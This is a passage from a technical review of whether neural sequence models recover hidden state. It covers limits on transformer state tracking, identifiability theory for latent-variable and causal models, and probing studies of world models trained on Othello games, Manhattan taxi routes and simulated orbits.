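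The last two changes leave the lookup available, so the lookup alone cannot explain the original failure. Frydenlund argues that success depends on whether the training data include easier versions of the tracing problem. In one experiment that supports this, models first had to list the two ends of every arm in a fixed order, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The models often found the first node to list but could not match it with the other end of its arm. This step involved no choice between arms, which suggests that the difficulty lies in following the arm rather than in planning.

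These results refute the claim that next-token training cannot solve the path-star task at all. They do not yet provide a general method, because every change Frydenlund tried stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous. It is also unknown why the models need the easier versions.

### Writing out the steps

The limits on constant-depth transformers apply to a single pass. A language model makes a new pass for each token it writes and can read its earlier tokens. If it writes down the state after each symbol, the next pass needs only that state and the next symbol. For example, a model following a ball under five cups has to apply only one shuffle to one position in each pass. A fixed-depth transformer can do this for as many steps as it has room to write, even though the five-cup automaton is non-solvable. Writing out reasoning step by step therefore changes which solutions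 current systems can use.

Liu and colleagues tried to fix the parity failures by placing the correct state after each input symbol during training and having the transformer fill in these states itself at test time. This scratchpad alone did not improve performance on longer sequences, because the model could still count instead of using the written states. They then added a recency bias, which increases attention to nearby symbols. With both changes, the transformer learned the step-by-step solution and stayed accurate when the share of ones changed and when the sequences became longer. However, it is slower because it must produce the states one after another.

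Written steps can also make a task much easier to learn. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) reports how many training examples various networks need to learn to add numbers modulo 5, in sequences of up to 20 numbers. A transformer that read the whole sequence and then wrote out the running totals needed about 1,700 examples. When it had to give each total immediately after reading the corresponding number, without seeing its earlier answers, it needed about 2 million. An LSTM showed the opposite pattern. It needed 80 examples when it gave the totals immediately and 68,100 when it wrote them out afterwards, probably because it then had to remember the entire sequence.

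The transformers in this study reached a very low loss, but apparently without learning one rule for all lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the data needed to train one network on every length up to 10 with the total needed to train a separate network for each length. If a network learns a single reusable step, examples of one length should help with the others, so the single network should need less data. Transformers that wrote out the totals instead needed about 3.6 times as much data for the combined task as for the separate ones. LSTMs, when giving the totals immediately, needed far less for the combined task, and they also succeeded on sequences longer than any in training. Data requirements are only indirect evidence about a network's mechanism, but here they matched the results on longer sequences.

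Much larger models also have trouble carrying out long procedures reliably. In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 on long lists of variable assignments. All four did well when variables kept their values or received new ones. When the assignments added to a variable's current value or swapped values between variables, accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Each assignment is easy to carry out, but a single mistake in a chain of additions or swaps can change the final answer.

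## When do data determine the hidden variables behind them?

In the experiments on automata, the researchers knew the true state after every symbol and could check a network's answers against it. Usually, people have only the observations and hope that a model that fits them well has also found the hidden variables that produced them. Identifiability theory establishes when the data can justify that hope.

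Let θ stand for everything a statistical model leaves open, such as the weights of a neural network, and let P_θ be the distribution of observations that results. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call the model identifiable if

P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

Requiring two settings to be identical is often too strict, so statisticians allow them to differ by specified harmless changes, such as relabelling the hidden variables. A model is identifiable up to these changes if any two settings that produce the same distribution of observations differ only by one of them.

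Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate the definition with a simulated coin. A program draws a hidden number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads if z is at least zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. The model is therefore identifiable only up to a change in the units of z.

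Identifiability is a property of the model and doesn't depend on the training method. Two settings with the same distribution have the same expected loss, so no one can tell them apart by using more data or a better training algorithm. The hidden Markov machine with states L and R and the one with states L′ and R′ are such a pair.

### Rotating two normal variables

Suppose a program draws pictures of a disc from two hidden variables. The first, z₁, sets the disc's size and the second, z₂, its brightness. Both are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) and independent of each other. A function f, the decoder, turns them into a picture. Now define two new variables by rotating the old ones by 45 degrees:

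u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)/(2π), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so u and v are also independent standard normal variables.

A second program can therefore draw u and v directly, compute z₁ = (u − v)/√2 and z₂ = (u + v)/√2, and apply f. It produces every picture with the same probability as the first program. Models built like the two programs have the same loss, but their hidden variables mean different things. In the second program, raising u makes the disc larger and brighter, and raising v makes it smaller and brighter. The picture that the first program makes from z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1 comes from u ≈ 1.41 and v = 0 in the second.

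Any other angle works equally well, so there are infinitely many such programs. Statisticians have known this problem for decades from factor analysis, which models measurements as weighted sums of hidden, normally distributed factors.

For weighted sums, the problem disappears if the hidden variables are not normal. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are uniform between −1 and 1. Their possible pairs fill a square, which the 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. When u is at its maximum of 1.41, v must be 0, but when u is 0, v can be anything from −1.41 to 1.41. The rotated variables depend on each other, so they cannot be the independent causes. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to separate mixed signals. If at most one hidden variable is normal, and there are as many measurements as hidden variables, the data determine the hidden variables up to their order, scale and sign.

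### Why independence is not enough

This solution fails when the mixing can be nonlinear. In 1952, Darmois found a way to construct independent variables from almost any data, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999.

Different pairs of independent variables can perfectly explain the heights and weights of a large population. One pair is height and the percentile of each person's weight among people of the same height. At every height, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together determine weight. Another pair is weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight. A third is the sum of height and weight and the percentile of height among people with the same sum. Any of these pairs could be the variables behind the data.

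Assuming a particular distribution for the hidden variables doesn't help, because we can transform each one to have any distribution we like. We also can't use such data to refute the assumption that the variables are independent, since some set of independent variables always fits.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove a related result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates responds to only one of the true hidden variables. They show that for any two or more independent continuous variables, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the joint distribution stays the same. The proof constructs such a scrambling in three steps:

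1. Convert each variable to its percentile, and then to the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution.
2. Rotate the resulting independent normal variables so that each new one mixes all the old ones.
3. Reverse the first step to restore the original distributions.

For two variables that are uniform between 0 and 1, the first step turns the pair (0.84, 0.84) into roughly (1, 1). A 45-degree rotation takes this to (1.41, 0), and the last step gives (0.92, 0.50). If we raise only the first original variable, from 0.84 to 0.98, the result is (0.98, 0.23), so both new variables change.

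Each scrambling gives another generative process with the same observations. A representation that is disentangled for the original process is entangled for the scrambled one, and the observations cannot show which process produced them. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled representations without labels is impossible unless both the learning method and the data have a suitable bias. They add that real processes may have structure that a method can exploit, so the theorem does not rule out success in practice.

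Counterexamples of this kind are easy to overlook. In 2021, Wang and Jordan proposed a theorem whose only requirement was that the possible range of each hidden variable not depend on the others. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues refute it in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022), using a construction from the 1999 paper. They take two variables that are uniform on a square and rotate the points inside a circle of radius 0.9 by an angle that depends on their distance from the centre. Points on the circle stay where they are, while those at distance 0.4 turn by about 103 degrees. Each point stays at the same distance from the centre, so the distribution remains uniform on the square. Wang and Jordan then added an assumption about how any two candidate representations are related, but Ghosh and colleagues find it unclear what this requires of the process that generates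 the data.

### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods have the right biases in practice. They used variational autoencoders, in which an encoder network turns each image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. The six methods they studied each add a penalty to the usual loss to encourage disentanglement. The researchers trained each method on seven sets of images with known hidden variables, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. They evaluated the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, with six measures of disentanglement.

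The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which often led a run with a poor setting to score higher than one with a good setting.

Someone without labels would need another way to recognise the runs that happened to succeed. Some quantities that require no labels, among them the training loss and the reconstruction error, were tested for this purpose. Some correlated with disentanglement on some data sets, but not in a consistent pattern. Choosing settings that had worked elsewhere helped only slightly. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly selected one in 80.7% of trials when the data set and measure stayed the same, but in only 59.3% when the data set changed.

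These results show that the biases of six particular methods were unreliable on fairly simple images. The loss was also a poor guide to whether a model had found the hidden variables, even among models with the same architecture.

### Which variable is the cause?

The same ambiguity can arise when every variable is visible and only the direction of cause and effect is unknown. Let X be standard normal and let

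Y = 0.8X + noise,

where the noise is normal with variance 0.36 and independent of X. The variance of Y is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. Now reverse the roles: let Y be standard normal and let X = 0.8Y + noise, again with noise of variance 0.36. Both variables still have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. Means and covariances fully determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models give exactly the same data.

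A third model gives the same data too. A hidden standard normal variable C causes both X and Y, each of which equals 0.894C plus its own independent noise of variance 0.2. The three models make identical predictions for someone who merely observes X or Y, but different ones for someone who sets a variable by hand:

| | X causes Y | Y causes X | C causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of Y after observing X = 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
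| Mean of Y after setting X to 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of X after setting Y to 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

A forecaster that always predicts 0.8X for Y has an average squared error of 0.36 on observed data, which is the lowest possible. If Y causes X and someone sets X to 2, the forecaster still predicts 1.6, but Y has mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error is then 1 + 1.6² = 3.56, almost ten times as large. A few experiments that set X by hand would reveal this problem, but no amount of further observation would.

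Non-normal noise can reveal the direction of causation without an experiment. Suppose X and the noise are both uniform and X causes Y. When Y is at its maximum, X and the noise must both be at theirs, so X cannot vary, but it can when Y is in the middle of its range. A model in which Y causes X would therefore need noise that depends on Y, which contradicts the model's assumptions. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that this argument is a form of ICA, with X and the noise as the hidden variables. It assumes that the relationship is linear and that X and Y have no hidden common cause such as C.

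### What restores identifiability, and what it costs

Researchers have found several ways to make hidden variables identifiable despite nonlinear mixing. Each requires either stronger assumptions about how the data were generated or more information than a single set of independent observations contains.

**Auxiliary variables.** The most influential of these results, from *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019), assumes that we also observe a variable, such as a class label or time period, that changes the distributions of the hidden variables. Suppose size and brightness both have variance 1 in one batch of pictures, but brightness has variance 4 in another. In the second batch, the rotated variables u and v from the disc example have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, which rules out the rotated model.

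The argument also works for nonlinear mixing because the decoder stays the same in every batch. A nonlinear decoder stretches some regions and squeezes others, which changes the density of the observations, but it does so by the same factor in each batch. The factor cancels when we compare two batches. Without observation noise, this gives

log p₁(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ [log p₁(zᵢ) − log p₀(zᵢ)],

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the batches. The left side depends only on the observations, and the right side has one term for each hidden variable. Any two models that fit the data must agree on this sum for every pair of batches. With enough different batches, these equations force the terms in one model to be linear combinations of the terms in the other. Under slightly stronger conditions, they match one to one.

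The theorem requires the hidden variables to be independent within each batch and to have distributions from an exponential family. Different values of these variables must produce different noise-free observations. If k numbers describe how each of n distributions changes, u must take at least nk + 1 values whose effects differ enough. Five normal variables with changing means and variances therefore need at least 11 batches. If the variables are normal and only their means change, the rotation problem remains, because the rotated variables are still independent in every batch.

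In a simulation with five hidden variables and 40 batches, the method recovered the variables with an average correlation above 0.95, while three kinds of autoencoder that ignored u failed. The published paper also claimed the result for discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew that claim after finding an error in its proof. The theorem therefore does not directly cover text, which consists of discrete tokens.

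**Time structure.** Independent time series must be independent at every delay, which gives many more conditions to check. Suppose size changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one picture and the next, and brightness is drawn afresh each time. The rotated variable u then has a correlation of −0.45 with the previous value of v, which reveals the rotation. But if both variables are normal and change equally slowly, the correlation is zero and the rotation stays hidden. An early theorem therefore required every hidden series to have a different pattern of correlation over time. Later work by Hyvärinen and Morioka removed that requirement, but it needs each series to depend strongly enough on its own past and have a distribution far enough from normal.

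Two instruments may record the same hidden variables in different ways. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds functions of the two recordings whose outputs correlate as strongly as possible. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) proves that a nonlinear version recovers the hidden variables up to an affine map if their distribution belongs to a broad class specified in the paper. The recovered variables are free of nonlinear distortion but may still be rotated.

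**Limits on the mixing.** A local isometry is a decoder that preserves lengths locally, as rolling up a sheet of paper does. If the decoder is a local isometry and the hidden variables are independent and not normally distributed, the data determine the variables up to their order and sign. This restriction is severe because, with only as many measurements as hidden variables, a local isometry can only rotate, reflect and shift them. Curved shapes are possible only when there are more measurements than hidden variables, as when a flat sheet rolls up in three-dimensional space.

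**Interventions.** Experiments that change only some of the hidden variables can remove ambiguity that the other methods leave. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) considers hidden variables that change over time and produce recordings of brain activity. If the changes from one step to the next are normally distributed, observation alone determines these variables up to an affine map. Interventions reduce the remaining ambiguity to the variables' order, scale and zero point, provided that for every pair of variables, some intervention affects exactly one of them. Three interventions can meet this condition for eight variables if each affects a suitable group of four.

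Most of these results treat the hidden variables as independent, but real causes often affect one another. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves an identifiability result for data from several environments that allows nonlinear causal relations among the hidden variables and an almost unrestricted decoder. A recovered variable may still be mixed with certain direct causes. The theorem assumes that noise is additive and that no two causal effects cancel each other exactly, a condition called faithfulness.

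### Conditions that the data may not reveal

If the true process meets the conditions of a theorem of this kind, the theorem guarantees that no other process meeting them fits the data equally well. It does not guarantee that the true process meets them. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026), which examines what hospital records can reveal about patients' physiology, distinguishes whether data could refute a hypothesis from whether they could confirm it. For example, the hypothesis that X causes Y, with normally distributed X and noise, implies that Y is normally distributed. A lopsided distribution of Y would refute this hypothesis, but normal data could not confirm it, because a model in which Y causes X would fit them equally well.

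Relaxing some assumptions makes nearly every model unidentifiable. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) studies models that leave the distribution of the hidden variables open. For almost every parameter setting, changing that distribution can compensate exactly for any small enough change in the parameters. Fixing any finite list of moments, such as the mean and variance, does not restore identifiability. Even the number of hidden variables can be ambiguous.

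Identifiability can also be too fragile to be useful. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) discusses a theorem that the data determine a piecewise linear decoder up to a linear map when the hidden variables are normal. But enough small linear pieces can approximate any smooth decoder as closely as desired, including one that rotates points by an angle that depends on their distance from the centre. Such a rotation leaves the distribution of two independent standard normal variables unchanged, so its piecewise linear approximation produces almost the same data distribution as a decoder that leaves every point unchanged.

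Buchholz and Schölkopf tested this case by starting a variational autoencoder at the correct solution, but training moved it to a simple rotation of the data. The two solutions are in theory distinguishable from the data, but the difference was too small to outweigh the autoencoder's bias towards simple functions. They prove that local isometries are more robust. If a decoder is close to a local isometry, the data still determine it up to a linear map and a small error.

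Many earlier proofs split the observations into three groups that must be independent once we know the hidden variables. For example, the results of three medical tests might be related only through the disease they measure. If two of the tests use the same faulty machine, the assumption fails. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) develops guarantees that can hold even when it does. Such results require fewer unverified assumptions, but they still need others in place of the ones they drop.

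Researchers can test how useful the theorems are in practice on systems whose hidden variables are known, but the usual scores can mislead. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that a score can be high without identifiability, even with unlimited data, if its assumptions do not suit the hidden variables. For example, suppose two hidden variables have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. If a model stores two copies of their sum and nothing else, each copy has a correlation of 0.97 with each variable, but the model has lost the difference between the variables.

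In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a box containing a coloured light, two rotating polarizing filters, a camera and several sensors. The five hidden variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. They tested one method that relies on interventions, one on several views and one on time. None recovered the variables consistently.

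The method based on interventions received 60,000 images, including a batch from an intervention on each variable. It scored 0.285 out of a perfect 1. When a noiseless simulator replaced the real box, the score rose to 0.891. Gamella and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the real images, which violates the method's assumption that the hidden variables determine each image exactly. The method based on several views could not separate the two filter angles, although one view included a sensor reading that almost perfectly matched one of them.

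Most of the methods also did badly on the simulated data, so violated assumptions cannot explain all of these failures. An ordinary network trained on images labelled with the correct settings reliably recovered all five variables from new images, which shows that the images contained the necessary information.

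## Do models trained on routes, games and orbits recover the world that produced them?

Gamella and colleagues could check each method's results because they knew the true settings of their light and filters. In board games, street maps and planetary orbits, researchers also know the state behind every sequence, so they can look for it in a network trained only on the sequences.

### The board behind an Othello transcript

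In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, such as D6 or C5. A reader must know the colour of every disc to work out which moves are legal, and a single move can change the colour of several discs.

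In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised transcripts cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training set excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves.

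The researchers then tried to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7% wrong at the best depth, but such a probe might compute much of the board state itself. The researchers therefore changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. The model's predictions then closely matched the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can produce.

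*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes failed. The network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine" or "yours"), not whether it is black or white. Converting one to the other requires an XOR of the disc's owner and whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot compute. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right on up to 99.6% of squares. The relabelling loses no information, because the transcript shows whose turn it is.

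The result does not depend on one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### A board computed by many local rules

A person would work out the current board by replaying the game one move at a time. The network cannot do this because it has only eight layers and a game can last up to 60 moves.

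In the second half of Othello games, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer of the network than the complete board, so the network does not always work out the board first. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

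*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that earlier researchers had found in a single neuron. If a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is correct if the disc on A4 has trapped the two beside it. It can be wrong if the move trapped discs only in another direction, and other parts of the network then have to correct it.

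Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree applied at most four yes-or-no tests in a row to the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

The researchers then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 8% of those where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore affect the predictions as expected, but the effect is incomplete, so the network must have other mechanisms too. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate, a set of circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move without following such rules.

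The network has recovered the hidden variables up to relabelling, but apparently not the steps of computation. An ordinary Othello program applies one rule for trapping discs at every square, so if the rule is right in one corner of the board, it is right in all of them. A collection of local rules can be right in some positions and wrong in others, so testing it in common positions provides less evidence about rare ones.

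### Testing a model's map of Manhattan

Checking whether a model's next move is legal can miss large errors. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that keeps no record of the game and always gives the seven columns equal probability proposes only legal moves in more than 99% of possible positions.

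"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests, based on whether different histories lead to the same state, and applies them to taxi routes. The map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as north or south-west. The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths calculated after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks.

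The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The model continues the first route 30 times, using only turns it gives a probability above 1%. The researchers then check whether it also gives each of those turns more than 1% after the second route. If it fails to do so for even one turn, it has not treated the two routes alike.

The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different states and considers the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

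| Training data | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The percentages of legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. A linear probe also identified the current intersection in at least 91% of cases, so the older tests suggested that all three models had learned the map.

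Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. For the random-walk model, the resulting map included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. The researchers then took a set of correct routes and randomly corrupted the same share of them as the model had gotten wrong. These routes produced a map much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's errors were not just occasional random deviations from an accurate map.

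The models also produced fewer valid routes when forced to take detours. When random legal turns replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's choices, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model did far better, producing valid routes 74% of the time when random legal turns replaced three-quarters of its choices, and 51% of the time when the replacements were the legal turns to which it assigned the lowest probability.

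Two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained performed very differently on the same tests. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, while the one trained on championship games scored zero. With 10% of moves replaced at random, the random-game model completed 97% of games legally and the championship model 5%. The random-game model had also seen 20 million games, compared with only about 110,000 for the championship model, so the difference could come from random play, more data or both.

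### What the failures show

The shortest-path models scored low, but even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would score badly for distinction recall, because it would give no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. A detour also creates a history that never occurs in such data, so the loss does not constrain what the model does next, as with the opening abaa in the language of a's and b's. These models failed to learn the street map, but much of the map was irrelevant to the process that generated their data.

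Random walks can take any street, so the random-walk model provides a fairer test. The compression test is strict, so the model's score of 0.50 could reflect a low failure rate. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of failing, half of all pairs would fail at least once in 30 attempts. The model scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues tested continuations of a single turn.

The length of training and the training objective also affect the scores. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that the original study made only one pass through its training data, and that performance on this benchmark generally keeps improving with further training. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression from objectives that extend beyond the next token.

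*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) presents a more direct challenge by examining the random-walk model's activations. Beckmann and colleagues found a direction for each intersection, and for 99.6% of the intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. The model uses this information, since changing the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination could make it choose the turn that leads from that intersection to the destination.

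The model encoded the streets too, though the evidence is less complete. When the researchers inserted the direction for one intersection and gave the model a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of the streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3%. The model also encoded the bearing of the destination. Removing this information left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

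The model makes illegal turns even though its map is mostly correct. Beckmann and colleagues trace these errors to how it stores its position. The directions in activation space that represent more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of that space, so they overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, activity along another direction can make the model choose a turn that is legal elsewhere but not there. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

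This mainly happened in conditions that were rare in training. Training routes usually started nine moves from their destination, but those used to reconstruct the map started a median of 32 moves away. After a long drive, with the destination still far away, the signal weakened sharply. Under these conditions the model took an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides.

The compression failures have a similar explanation. They arose after the two routes had reached their shared intersection, as the continuations grew long. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair the activations placed both routes at the correct intersection. Moving the destination further away lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, but the model still located the intersection correctly at the end of both routes in 99.8% of cases.

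Both studies can therefore be right about this model. Vafa and colleagues tested its output, which does not follow the true map reliably, but the model contains a much better map than its output suggests. This does not defend the shortest-path models, whose internal maps may be worse.

### Measuring what a model learns next

Another way to test whether a model has learned a set of states is to teach it something new about them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call their version an inductive bias probe. Unlike a linear probe, it retrains the model on a few examples and examines how the model generalises from them.

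Suppose the model was trained on a walker who moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five places. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Give each place a label, 0 or 1, by tossing a coin.
2. Take 100 examples of sequences and label each according to the place where the walker ends up.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Use the fine-tuned model to label other sequences.
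5. Return to the original model and repeat with new coin tosses, for a total of 100 rounds.

A place that the examples do not cover has no single correct label, so the two measures test whether the model's labels depend on the place. The first, *respecting state*, is high if sequences that end at the same place receive the same label. The second, *distinguishing state*, is high if sequences that end at different places do not consistently receive the same label. On both scales, 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. A model that labels every sequence 0 scores 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing state.

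The researchers compared models trained on next-move prediction with untrained networks fine-tuned on the same small tasks. Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models. Each cell gives the untrained score and then the trained one:

| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
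| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

All the trained models almost always predicted legal moves, but in Othello none came close to the ideal on both measures. On the line, scores were high with only two places and fell as the line grew longer. The transformer did consistently worse on the line than the recurrent and state-space models.

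Surprisingly, the transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored the same as an untrained one at treating openings that reach the same board alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. One reason may be that Othello offers an easy partial solution. Two openings can lead to the same board only if they fill the same squares. A network that tracked only which squares had been filled, ignoring the order of moves, would therefore always treat such openings alike and would confuse only boards that differ just in colour. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing openings that were rearrangements of one another, but their test also included the incomplete openings, which can fill different squares.

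### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the trained models grouped boards by their legal next moves. In random games every legal move is about equally likely, so the best prediction is the same for any two boards with the same legal moves.

They divided the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the rest. All five kinds of network showed such a gap, both in Othello and on the line, where the three middle places allow the same moves and only the two ends differ.

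In a related experiment, models were fine-tuned to output the whole board. Even when they got the board wrong, their version often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so they had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal next moves.

A model trained only to predict the next move can naturally fail by treating states with the same legal moves as the same state, but this cannot fully explain the results. A perfect predictor must eventually distinguish two boards that have the same legal moves now but different ones later, and the linear probes for Othello read nearly all the squares correctly. A model can also represent states similarly without merging them. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions in the activations, but these directions were still distinct enough to identify almost every intersection.

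They also found that this arrangement helps the model recover from mistakes. If it briefly mistakes one intersection for another with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal, and it can recover its position from the preceding steps. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, however, the model may treat similar activations alike. In that case, a low score for distinguishing states shows how the model generalises but does not prove that it had merged the states.

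### Accurate orbits, strange forces

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of coordinates from these systems. On new systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

Planets move little between observations, so even a predictor that repeats the last position gets a high R². Mean squared error is more informative. The transformer's error was about 6,000 times smaller than that predictor's for predictions one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

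The researchers then tested whether the model would generalise according to Newtonian mechanics. They fine-tuned it on small data sets whose labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model gave different answers for systems in very similar states and similar answers for systems in very different states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. According to Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is

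F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, the researchers gave the model 1% of the true forces as training data, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions.

Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses and positions to a simple method that copies the answers of the two most similar known cases. The same formula search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

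Part of this test depends on a planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its path, because doubling the mass doubles both the gravitational pull on the planet and its resistance to acceleration. The study also left out the planets' pull on one another. A model could therefore predict these coordinates perfectly and represent a planet's acceleration without representing the force on it.

Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. In the experiment with formulas, they included two known forces from each test system, which is enough to work out the effect of the masses if the model uses the inverse-square rule. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move visibly, but its force formula contained 1/exp(r) instead of 1/r². Missing information about mass therefore does not fully explain the failure.

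### Does fine-tuning measure knowledge?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test, so a poor result may mean that the network lacked the relevant information or that the new training damaged it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that such damage explains much of the orbit result.

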